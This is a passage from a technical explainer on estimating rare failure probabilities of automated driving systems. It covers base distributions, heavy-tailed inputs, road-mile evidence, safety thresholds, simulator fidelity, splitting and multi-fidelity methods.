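The threshold of 0.1 seconds to collision, which also counts some near misses as failures, matters even more. In the 2018 study of a lidar policy, raising the threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds made "failures" 150 times more common, which would shorten the distance between them by the same factor.

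OpenPilot had driven more than ten million miles by 2019. At one failure per 1,250 miles, it would have failed about 8,000 times, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The estimate is clearly not a crash rate for OpenPilot on the road. The lack of incidents doesn't refute the simulation, though, because attentive drivers prevent crashes and most near misses go unreported.

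Norden and colleagues could compare their simulated failure rate only with disengagement rates, which count how often a human driver takes over from the automated system, and they advise strong caution in making the comparison. Comma AI claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018, or about one every 45 miles at the simulated speed. Waymo claimed one per 11,000 miles, Cruise one per 5,200, Zoox one per 1,900 and Nuro one per 1,000. The companies had no common standard for when a driver should take over and did not publish their own. For the same car, the rate rises with a nervous safety driver and falls on an easy route. Many takeovers also occur when no crash would have followed, and a driver who reacts too late may crash without a disengagement.

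### Where the base distribution comes from

The OpenPilot study assumed a distribution for the weather. It modeled the other drivers using generative adversarial imitation learning on recorded highway traffic. In this method, one neural network drives while a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recordings, and the first is trained to make the second misclassify its driving as recorded. The study then fitted a normal distribution to the weights in the driving network's last layer by bootstrapping, which repeats a fit on random resamples of the data. The spread of this distribution reflects how much the fit depends on the particular recordings, and it may not match the differences between real drivers.

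All five surrounding cars also share the same weights within a run. Suppose one driver in 100 is aggressive. If each car's style were drawn independently, about 5% of runs would contain at least one aggressive driver, usually only one. Because the cars share a style, 1% of runs would instead contain five aggressive drivers and the rest would contain none.

Simpler traffic models use an equation for each driver. In *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (Kong, Zhang and Sun, 2026), the equation calculates acceleration from quantities such as the driver's desired speed and preferred gap, and a random residual accounts for what it misses. Kong and colleagues note that several sets of parameters can explain the same recorded drive equally well, but most calibrations keep only the best-fitting set. Kong and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of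 parameters for each driver, because a credible simulation also has to capture uncertainty and tail outcomes across the driver population.

How strongly the residual is correlated over time can determine how often extreme outcomes occur. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second squared. If it is independent at each of 40 steps over four seconds, the errors mostly cancel, and the driver ends up at least 1 metre per second too fast in about seven runs in 100 million. If the same residual persists for all four seconds, this happens in 20% of runs. Kong and colleagues test both an independent residual and one that is correlated over time, which falls between these extremes.

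Recordings rarely contain enough extreme behaviour to settle such choices. A type of cut-in that accounts for one in 100,000 would appear on average 0.12 times in the 12,443 cut-ins used in the Zenseact study, so its estimated probability depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies how much this matters when many random inputs add up to a rare event. With light-tailed inputs, such as normally distributed ones, the event usually comes from many moderate contributions, which ordinary data describe well. With heavy-tailed inputs, it usually comes from one enormous value that the data may not contain. For an event with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, 1,000 observations of light-tailed inputs gave about as good an estimate as a million observations of heavy-tailed ones.

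Estimates from too few heavy-tailed observations were usually far too low, and bootstrap confidence intervals greatly understated the error. Extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest observations, helped somewhat but could introduce bias. The safest remedy Huang and colleagues found was to collect many more than $1/p$ observations. For driving, the difficulty with heavy tails suggests that failures from an accumulation of small tracking errors may be easier to estimate than failures from one driver's extreme manoeuvre.

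### A failure at five standard deviations

Even a small error in modeling a light tail can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose a policy fails when a normally distributed disturbance, such as the sudden braking of the car ahead, exceeds its mean by five times the standard deviation that the tester assumed. The estimated failure probability is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the threshold is 4.55 true standard deviations above the mean, and the true probability is $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$, about ten times the estimate.

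The error grows with the rarity of the failure:

| Failure threshold, in assumed standard deviations | Estimated probability | True probability if the real standard deviation is 10% larger | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 2.4 |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 4.4 |
| 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.6 |
| 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 25 |

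The sampling error in the earlier splitting example was 39%. More runs would reduce it, but the estimate would still converge to the wrong value.

About 50 independent measurements are enough to estimate a normal standard deviation to within 10%, and 5,000 to within 1%. A 1% error would change the estimated probability of a disturbance beyond five standard deviations by a factor of only about 1.3, provided the disturbance really is normal. Student's $t$ distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution near the middle, but when it is scaled to the same standard deviation, the probability beyond five standard deviations is $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, about 400 times higher than under the normal distribution.

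A tester can check how sensitive an estimate is without new simulations. If $\pi_0'$ is another plausible density for the conditions of a run, the failure probability under it is

$$p' = p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_0'(X)}{\pi_0(X)}\right],$$

where the average runs over the failures under the original distribution. Splitting over scenario settings has already produced approximate samples of those. The check is unreliable if $\pi_0'$ makes a kind of failure common that splitting seldom or never reached, and it can't tell the tester which density is right.

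### What road miles can show

Driving on real roads avoids the need for a base distribution, but it takes a long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock argued that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. As with naive Monte Carlo, the number is large because failures are rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate with a relative error of 10% would take about ten billion miles.

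One company is now close to the lower figure. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American urban areas. It publishes these comparisons with human drivers, in crashes per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
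| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The published difference in serious crashes implies that Waymo had about three, while the benchmark predicts 58. Three crashes are enough to show that the rate is below the benchmark, but they only narrow it to between about 0.002 and 0.03 per million miles, a 14-fold range. Even a record with no fatal accidents would prove little yet, because a fleet that averages one per 100 million miles would have a 7% chance of driving this far without any.

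Waymo calculated these figures itself, using public crash reports so that others can check them. The human benchmark covers surface streets only, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that covered about 50 million miles. For crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the study found a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that other companies don't have to publish comparable mileage, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rates.

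Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo is compared with an average human-driven fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's miles also span years of software updates, so the crash rate over those miles isn't that of the newest version alone.

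Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety only by test driving the "approval trap". They propose measuring how often each component fails and calculating the system's failure probability from those rates. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A cautious Bayesian estimate, which adds one failure to each count and two encounters to the total, gives miss probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Getting the same estimate by testing the braking system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

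That hundredfold saving depends on the two sensors failing independently. If fog blinds both at once in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability is ten times higher than it would be under independence, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would probably include no such fog.

### Is a ranking safer than a rate?

A developer may only need to know whether a new version is safer than the old one. Some errors cancel in this comparison. If the estimated exposure to a scenario is three times too high, both versions' estimated failure rates in that scenario are three times too high, so their order stays the same. If the new version fails only in runs where the old one also fails, it is at least as safe under every base distribution.

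Otherwise the order can change. Suppose policy E fails once in 100,000 dry runs and 40 times in 100,000 rainy ones, while policy F fails five times in 100,000 dry runs and ten times in 100,000 rainy ones. If it rains in 10% of runs, E's failure probability is $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$ and F's is $5.5 \times 10^{-5}$, so E is slightly safer. If it rains in 42% of runs, as in the OpenPilot simulation, the probabilities are $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ and $7.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and F is more than twice as safe. The order changes when it rains in about 12% of runs. Reporting the dry and rainy probabilities separately would let readers weight them by how often it rains in a given city.

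Real crash rates also vary by location. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A car with a rate of 0.2 in both cities would have twice the human rate in Phoenix and about half the human rate in San Francisco.

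*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) ranks cars by how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for them, without using scenario probabilities. It presents a theorem that for highly automated vehicles this gives approximately the same result as comparing crash rates. That may hold when the scenarios on which two cars differ are about equally likely, but it can't hold in general. In the earlier example of four measurement errors, the method would rank policy A as safer than policy B, although A fails far more often.

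Rankings from difficult tests may also not hold in ordinary driving. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, most of the eight open autopilots tested could pass a critical test and still fail a less critical one.

### How low is low enough

A common criterion is "positive risk balance", which requires automated driving to carry less risk than human driving. *Risk Management Core* (2023) attributes it to the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also names a French criterion, GAMAB, which requires a system to be at least as good overall as existing ones.

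Werling and colleagues require the system's injury rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1, to be below the human rate at each level of severity, counting only crashes that the system causes. In their illustrative example, human drivers have 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, which sets a limit of $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ severe or fatal injuries per hour before the safety factor. In simulation, a severe or fatal injury occurs in $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ of encounters with the partially blocked lane. At 0.02 encounters per hour, the rate is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined.

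Reversing the calculation gives a target for the simulation. If the blocked lane may account for a tenth of the limit, its injury probability must be below $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per encounter. If injury is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% would take 133 million naive runs or, by the earlier formula, about 135,000 runs with splitting. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting or importance sampling when the simulation runs the car's actual software, because millions of such runs take too long.

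*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a limit for each scenario and level of severity instead. Such limits need a fixed list of scenarios, because a developer could otherwise split a failing scenario into ten narrower ones, each with a tenth of the exposure, and all ten might pass.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that developers should prove that the remaining risk is below a stated threshold. They cite $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft, $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects, and a crash rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ "per population" for autonomous vehicles, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. The unit "per population" is unclear. If it means crashes per inhabitant per year, the limit would allow only about 170 crashes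 a year in the United States, or one in roughly 18 billion miles at today's traffic volume, which would be very strict even if it covered only fatal crashes.

Their sufficient condition for meeting a threshold $\theta$ adds the possible errors to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\hat p + \Delta_{\text{sampling}} + \Delta_{\text{system}} + \Delta_{\text{environment}} < \theta.$$

They apply it only to scenarios that formal methods have not already proved safe. Splitting reduces only the sampling error. For the failure at five standard deviations, with a threshold of $10^{-6}$ per run, the estimate of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ plus twice a sampling error of 39% is $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$, which seems to pass. If the assumed standard deviation is 10% too small, adding the resulting environment error raises the total to about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, three times the threshold. He and colleagues acknowledge that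 this error is hard to quantify, because real traffic distributions are irregular and have many dimensions. The total still excludes the system term, which covers differences between the simulated vehicle and the real one.

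## How simulator fidelity limits the estimate

No search algorithm, as Norden and colleagues warn, can correct for unrealistic rendering or unrealistic models of human behaviour.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something observed in simulation and its real-world counterpart. Because a test can combine real and simulated parts, the paper divides it into six components, including localization and the control software together with its computer. A tester has to judge the realism of each one.

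### From the simulator to the road

Even with a perfect base distribution, a failure probability from a simulator applies to the road only if:

- the sensors make the same errors,
- the vehicle moves in the same way,
- other road users react in the same way,
- the tested software is the software in the car,
- the simulated failure corresponds to real harm.

Neither of the two main driving studies meets all five conditions:

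| Condition | OpenPilot on the highway | Lane change with a lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Rendered camera images, no radar | Statistical model of the detector's errors |
| Vehicle | The simulator follows the planned path itself | Simple model without tyre slip |
| Other road users | React, using a learned driving model | Follow fixed paths |
| Software | The product's own networks, on other hardware and in a fixed order | Research tracker and controller |
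| Failure | Time-to-collision under 0.1 seconds, with no driver supervising | A broken traffic rule |

OpenPilot's failures clustered in direct sunlight and heavy rain, both of which CARLA's graphics engine renders. *REAP* (2026), which trains a parking policy in a more realistic simulator, notes that CARLA's hand-modelled objects look noticeably different from real ones, which hinders direct transfer to real cars. It is therefore uncertain whether low sun blinds the real camera system as often as the simulated one. The radar missing from the tests might also have prevented some of the crashes. Part of this is easy to check, because the test software Norden and colleagues built also accepts recorded images. A tester could feed it real footage of low sun and compare the network's uncertainty with its uncertainty on the rendered images.

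The error model that Innes and Ramamoorthy use in place of a detector accounts for a vehicle's position, orientation, size and visibility, but not for the weather or whether the detector missed the same vehicle one step earlier. Ignoring earlier misses can make the estimated failure probability much too low. In the earlier example of a tracker that deletes a car after three consecutive misses, independent misses with a 10% chance at each step gave a failure probability of 0.001. If each miss is followed by another 70% of the time, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7$, or 0.049. Checking the average miss rate would not reveal the difference, because the detector could still miss 10% of vehicles overall.

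The error model also covers only vehicles that are present. Real detectors sometimes report a vehicle that isn't there, and a car that brakes in response violates the rule against unnecessary braking. The estimate for that rule omits all of these failures.

The simulated car in the lane change follows a kinematic single-track model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one and assumes that they never slide sideways. This works well in gentle driving, but a car close to a crash is often braking or swerving at the limit of its grip. Stopping from 20 metres per second before an obstacle 25 metres ahead takes a constant deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which a good car can manage on a dry road. If a wet road allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, but a simulator that assumes dry grip everywhere would count the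 run as safe.

In a real car, OpenPilot's low-level controller adjusts the steering and throttle 100 times a second. To save computing time, Norden and colleagues had the simulator follow the planned path instead, at 20 steps per second, so their test could not reveal faults in that controller.

Simulated traffic that follows fixed paths can bias the estimate in either direction. In the lane change, the slow car cuts in after 0.6 seconds even if the car under test is already beside it. If a real driver would give way in nine out of ten such conflicts, the simulation makes collisions ten times too common. But a real driver might also speed up to close a gap, and the simulation would miss any collisions this caused.

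OpenPilot's programs normally exchange messages without waiting for one another, so their order of execution varies. Norden and colleagues forced the control components to run in sequence, which makes runs more repeatable. Splitting over scenario settings needs that repeatability, but running the components in sequence also removes failures caused by late messages. At 20 metres per second, a brake command that arrives 0.3 seconds late adds six metres to the stopping distance. A tester could account for message delays and still keep runs reproducible by measuring the delays in a real car and including them in $X$.

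Whether a simulated failure corresponds to real harm depends partly on the pass criteria. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes two ways these criteria can mislead. A test wrongly rejects a car if the car could not physically have handled the situation, and wrongly accepts one if the criteria are too loose. For example, a car that reaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed would pass the test even if it had not noticed the light.

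### Why average realism is not enough

Let $P_S$ be the distribution of complete runs in the simulator and $P_R$ the distribution of the same runs on the road. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event:

$$d = \sup_A \big|P_S(A) - P_R(A)\big|.$$

Failure is one such event, so the two failure probabilities satisfy

$$|p_R - p_S| \le d.$$

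With $d = 0.001$, a simulator could produce the same runs as reality 999 times out of 1,000. But if it gives a failure probability of $p_S = 10^{-6}$, the real probability could be anything from zero to about $10^{-3}$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% in that estimate would require $d$ to be at most $10^{-7}$.

Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it omits one fault. Once in 100,000 encounters, low sun blinds the real camera and the car crashes. The distance $d$ is only $10^{-5}$, yet the real failure probability is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ in the simulator. A developer who compares the simulator with 10,000 real encounters has about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

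Small errors also accumulate in a closed loop. If the simulator's distribution of the next state is off by 0.001 at each of 40 steps, its distribution over whole runs can be off by as much as 0.04.

However, a large $d$ doesn't prove the estimate is wrong. If all the trees in a simulator have slightly unnatural leaves, $d$ is close to 1 because an observer can tell every run from a real one, but the leaves may not affect the driving. The accuracy of the failure probability depends on how often the car would fail in simulation but not in reality, or the reverse. Measures of average similarity don't show this, whether they compare images or, as in some reinforcement-learning studies, average reward.

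### What photorealistic simulators add

Gaussian splatting is meant to close the visual gap between simulated and real images. It represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match recorded ones. It can then render the scene from other viewpoints.

*Real2Sim* (2026) reports renderings that closely match real camera images from the Waymo Open Dataset. For one sequence, the model was trained on frames 50 to 100 and the results shown are for frames 50 to 80, all of which were in the training data. A failing run is harder to render because the car under test may swerve to places where the recording car never drove, and the nearest real images may be metres away. Splitting selects these unusual runs, so the estimate depends most on renderings that are likely to be the least reliable.

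*Cam2Sim* (2026) uses a better comparison for closed-loop testing. A research vehicle drives a public urban road with three bends and parked cars that narrow the lane. The study compares this drive with two reconstructions in CARLA, one with CARLA's ordinary graphics and one with camera images from Gaussian splatting. This design can show whether changing the images changes the driving. But a single uneventful drive can't show whether the simulator models crashes accurately, and better images don't affect the other four conditions.

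A learned world model generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It may also generate the behaviour of other road users. Because one network then produces both, a tester can't easily separate an error in the images from an error in the traffic. If the network learned mostly from safe driving, the crashes it simulates are extrapolations.

### How splitting finds a simulator's faults

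A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen on the road. A car may vanish from the rendered image at a certain sun angle, or start from an impossible position, as some cars did in the Zenseact cut-in study. Splitting finds such failures even when they are extremely rare, and they can then dominate the result. A correct estimate still gives them the same weight as naive Monte Carlo would.

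Suppose simulator faults cause one failure in a million runs, and genuine failures have a probability of $10^{-4}$. Simulator faults then account for about 1% of all failures. If the developer improves the policy so that genuine failures become 1,000 times rarer, simulator faults account for 91% of the failures that remain. The estimate falls from $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, so failures appear to have become only 92 times rarer. Further improvements to the policy could lower the estimate by at most about 9%.

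Simulator faults can also disturb the search. If they give some runs very low safety scores from the start, those runs fill the early stages of splitting and crowd out the ancestors of real failures. The estimate can then undercount real failures while including many false ones.

A tester can look for false failures by replaying the failing runs in a better simulator under the same conditions. If a share $r$ of them fail again, the failure probability in the better simulator is

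$$p_B = r\,p_S + P_0(\text{the run fails only in the better simulator}).$$

If 20 of 50 failures recur, $r$ is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.07, provided that the 50 failures are independent. Failures that descend from the same ancestor aren't, so the tester should replay failures from as many different ancestors as possible. To estimate the last term of the formula, the tester also has to replay runs that came close to failure and some ordinary ones. Even these replays may miss a failure that the low-fidelity simulator can't produce, because there may be no warning signs of it in that simulator.

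Some failures can be replayed on a test track with soft dummy vehicles. The team can't reproduce the exact sensor noise or sunlight, so it has to repeat each scenario several times. Starting from the beginning of the run is also safer than starting just before the crash, because an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one state may still fail it from an intermediate state along the way. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found this inconsistency in most of the eight open autopilots it tested.

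### Calibrating the error model

For a statistical sensor model, the most direct remedy is to calibrate it against real data. If $q$ is the predicted chance that the detector misses a vehicle, the model is calibrated when

$$P(\text{miss} \mid q) = q$$

for every value of $q$. Among vehicles with a predicted miss rate of 5%, the real detector should then miss 5%. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest work on calibration as a way to improve their model.

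A model of a detector can be well calibrated across a whole data set and still be wrong in dangerous situations. Suppose failures happen mainly when a nearby car is turned sideways, and only 20 of the recorded examples show such a car. Even if the detector missed none of the 20, its true miss rate for such cars could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Three independent misses in a row have a probability of $10^{-6}$ at a predicted miss rate of 1%, but about 2,700 times that at 14%.

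Splitting can at least help developers decide which data to collect. The surviving runs show the distances, angles and lighting conditions under which the detector's errors lead to failure, so developers can record more real detections under those conditions.

### Combining cheap and accurate simulators

A developer may have one simulator that is accurate but slow and another that is fast but crude. Multi-fidelity methods run many tests in the fast one and use a smaller number in both to correct the result. Wang, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control*, combine models that differ in both detail and time step. With two models, their estimator is

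$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + a\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\right),$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails in the accurate simulator, $Z_i$ is 1 if it fails in the cheap one, and $N$ is larger than $n$. The first $n$ runs use the same random conditions in both simulators. The two averages of $Z$ have the same expected value, so the estimate is correct on average for the accurate simulator, however poor the cheap one is.

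With the best choice of $a$, the variance is

$$p_Y(1-p_Y)\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right),$$

where $p_Y$ is the failure probability in the accurate simulator and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two verdicts. If both simulators have the same small failure probability, $\rho$ is approximately the share of failures that they have in common.

For rare failures, the saving is smaller than it first appears. The table assumes a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, a target error of 10% and unlimited free runs of the cheap simulator:

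| Failures in common | Accurate runs needed |
|---|---|
| None (naive Monte Carlo) | 10 million |
| 50% | 7.5 million |
| 90% | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 200,000 |

Splitting in the accurate simulator alone would need about 90,000 runs by the earlier formula. The multi-fidelity estimator does badly here because the simulators rarely disagree. When the simulators share 90% of their failures, 1,000 paired runs contain 0.002 disagreements on average, so the correction is almost always zero.

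Wang and colleagues compared their method with subset simulation and found a smaller error with the same amount of computation. But their test system has five variables that drift randomly for one second, and it fails if any of them falls below zero. With independent noise, this happens in about 80% of runs. Subset simulation has no advantage at such a high probability, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for rare failures.

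Aylwin and Pinto (2026), in *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities*, combine the two ideas. They use splitting to find the runs on which the models could disagree, and spend the expensive simulations there. In the simplest case, the safety scores $f_c$ from the cheap simulator and $f_a$ from the accurate one never differ by more than $\delta$. The verdicts can then differ only in the band $B$, where $f_c$ is within $\delta$ of the failure threshold $\gamma$, so

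$$P_0(f_a < \gamma) = P_0(f_c < \gamma) + P_0(B)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_a < \gamma\} - \mathbf{1}\{f_c < \gamma\} \,\big|\, B\big].$$

Splitting estimates the probability of $B$ through a series of nested bands that close in on the threshold from both sides.

Suppose the low-fidelity simulator gives a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ and the band has a probability of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The tester runs 1,000 samples from the band in the accurate simulator. In 300 of them a safe run becomes a failure, and in 100 a failure becomes safe. The correction is $\frac{300 - 100}{1000} \times 3 \times 10^{-5} = 6 \times 10^{-6}$, which raises the estimate to $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$. If the samples are independent, the accurate runs add an error of about 4%. The multi-fidelity estimator would need millions of accurate runs for the same precision unless the two simulators agreed very closely.

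Aylwin and Pinto compared the method with an earlier one that uses accurate models only near the failure boundary but does not steer its samples there. With the same amount of computation, the method placed about 88 samples at the finest level close to the boundary, compared with three for the earlier method. But those tests used a simple mathematical function with failure probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.03. The other example was a partial differential equation with eight random parameters. Aylwin and Pinto leave rare events to future work.

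The bound $\delta$ is the main obstacle for driving. It must hold for every run, but a camera network may detect a car in one rendering and miss it in another, which changes the score from comfortably safe to a crash. To cover such cases, $\delta$ must be so large that the band includes almost every run, and the advantage is lost. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator separately for each state and control input, which might allow narrower bands where the two agree.

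All of these methods can correct the estimate only to what the best available simulator would give. Wang and colleagues treat their most detailed model as the truth, and the study of gap functions assumes that its detailed simulator is close to reality.

### Correcting the estimate with real driving

Real driving can in principle take the place of the accurate simulator. The developer records $n$ real encounters, reconstructs each of them in the simulator, and checks whether the policy fails in both versions. Every real failure either also occurs in the simulator or occurs only on the road, so

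$$p_R \le p_S + P(\text{the car fails only on the road}).$$

If none of the $n$ encounters fails on the road but not in simulation, the last term is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The Zenseact data contain 12,443 cut-ins, and that many pairs would give a limit of $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. A simulated probability of $10^{-6}$ would then support only the claim that the real one is below about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Lowering the limit to $10^{-6}$ would take three million pairs, and that much real driving would provide almost as strong a bound without the simulator.

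Near misses make better use of a small data set. Real encounters can supply the first factors in the splitting product, and the simulator only the rest:

$$\hat p = \frac{M_j}{n} \prod_{k=j+1}^{K} \hat P_k,$$

where $M_j$ is the number of real encounters that reach level $j$, and $\hat P_k$ is the simulated probability of reaching level $k$ from the level before. With six levels and factors of 0.1, 10,000 real encounters contain about 1,000 runs below the first level, 100 below the second and ten below the third. The developer can measure the first two factors together with an error of 10% and roughly check the third.

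The other factors still depend on the simulator. If each of the last four is 1.5 times too high, the estimate is about five times too high. The simulated part has to start from the states in which real encounters reached the level. Those states include the policy's memory, which a recording may not contain. The method also can't correct for failures without a preceding near miss, such as those caused by a sudden sensor blackout.

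### Absolute figures and comparisons

Song and colleagues report that a question about validating simulators and managing the gap between simulation and reality ranked third among 12 questions from practitioners at Volvo Cars, scoring 4.20 out of 5. The practitioners asked about simulators based on game engines, Gaussian splatting and diffusion models.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a credibility assessment when a manufacturer relies on virtual tests. The assessment considers what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, how much training their users need, and whether they suit their purpose. It can support using a simulator for ordinary manoeuvres, but it is much weaker support for an estimate of a very small failure probability. Even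 if 100 track tests all match the simulator, the car could still fail in reality but not in simulation in up to 3% of such situations.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* concludes that current methods can't give strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of autopilots. For absolute failure probabilities, direct evidence extends down to roughly the limit of $3/n$. Any estimate below that depends on an argument that the simulator is right about situations in which nobody has compared it with reality. This argument may be convincing for something well understood, such as braking distance, but it is much harder to make for a camera network in unusual light. Norden and colleagues similarly recommend real-world testing to confirm the evidence from simulation, not to replace it.

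Comparing two systems requires less simulator fidelity than estimating a failure probability. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark in CARLA, doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. It pairs each unfamiliar situation with a familiar one at the same location and with the same traffic, so the difference between the two results comes from the change being tested. A developer can compare two software versions in the same way. If their true failure probabilities are $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, and simulator faults add $10^{-6}$ to each, the measured improvement is 5.5 times instead of ten, but the versions are still ranked correctly.

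A simulator can rank versions in the wrong order if its faults affect them differently. For example, one that draws rain badly may penalise a camera-based version but not one that relies on lidar. Training can cause the same problem, because a policy trained in the simulator may adapt to its faults and look safer there than a policy trained on real data, even if it is more dangerous on the road. Testing both policies in a simulator that neither used for training would reduce this bias.

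For regression testing, the developer can keep the failing runs and repeat them after every update. Norden and colleagues warn that a fixed set of tests leads to overfitting and false confidence, so the developer should also repeat the splitting search to look for new failures.

A failure in an imperfect simulator can still reveal a real fault. In one OpenPilot crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported that it was very uncertain about the position of the car ahead. The planner used an average position, which had shifted forward, without allowing for this uncertainty, and accelerated into the other car. Real sunlight may blind the camera more or less often than CARLA's does, so the simulated frequency of this crash may be wrong. But the planner could make the same mistake whenever something else makes the perception system equally uncertain, and a developer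 can fix the planner without knowing how often that happens.
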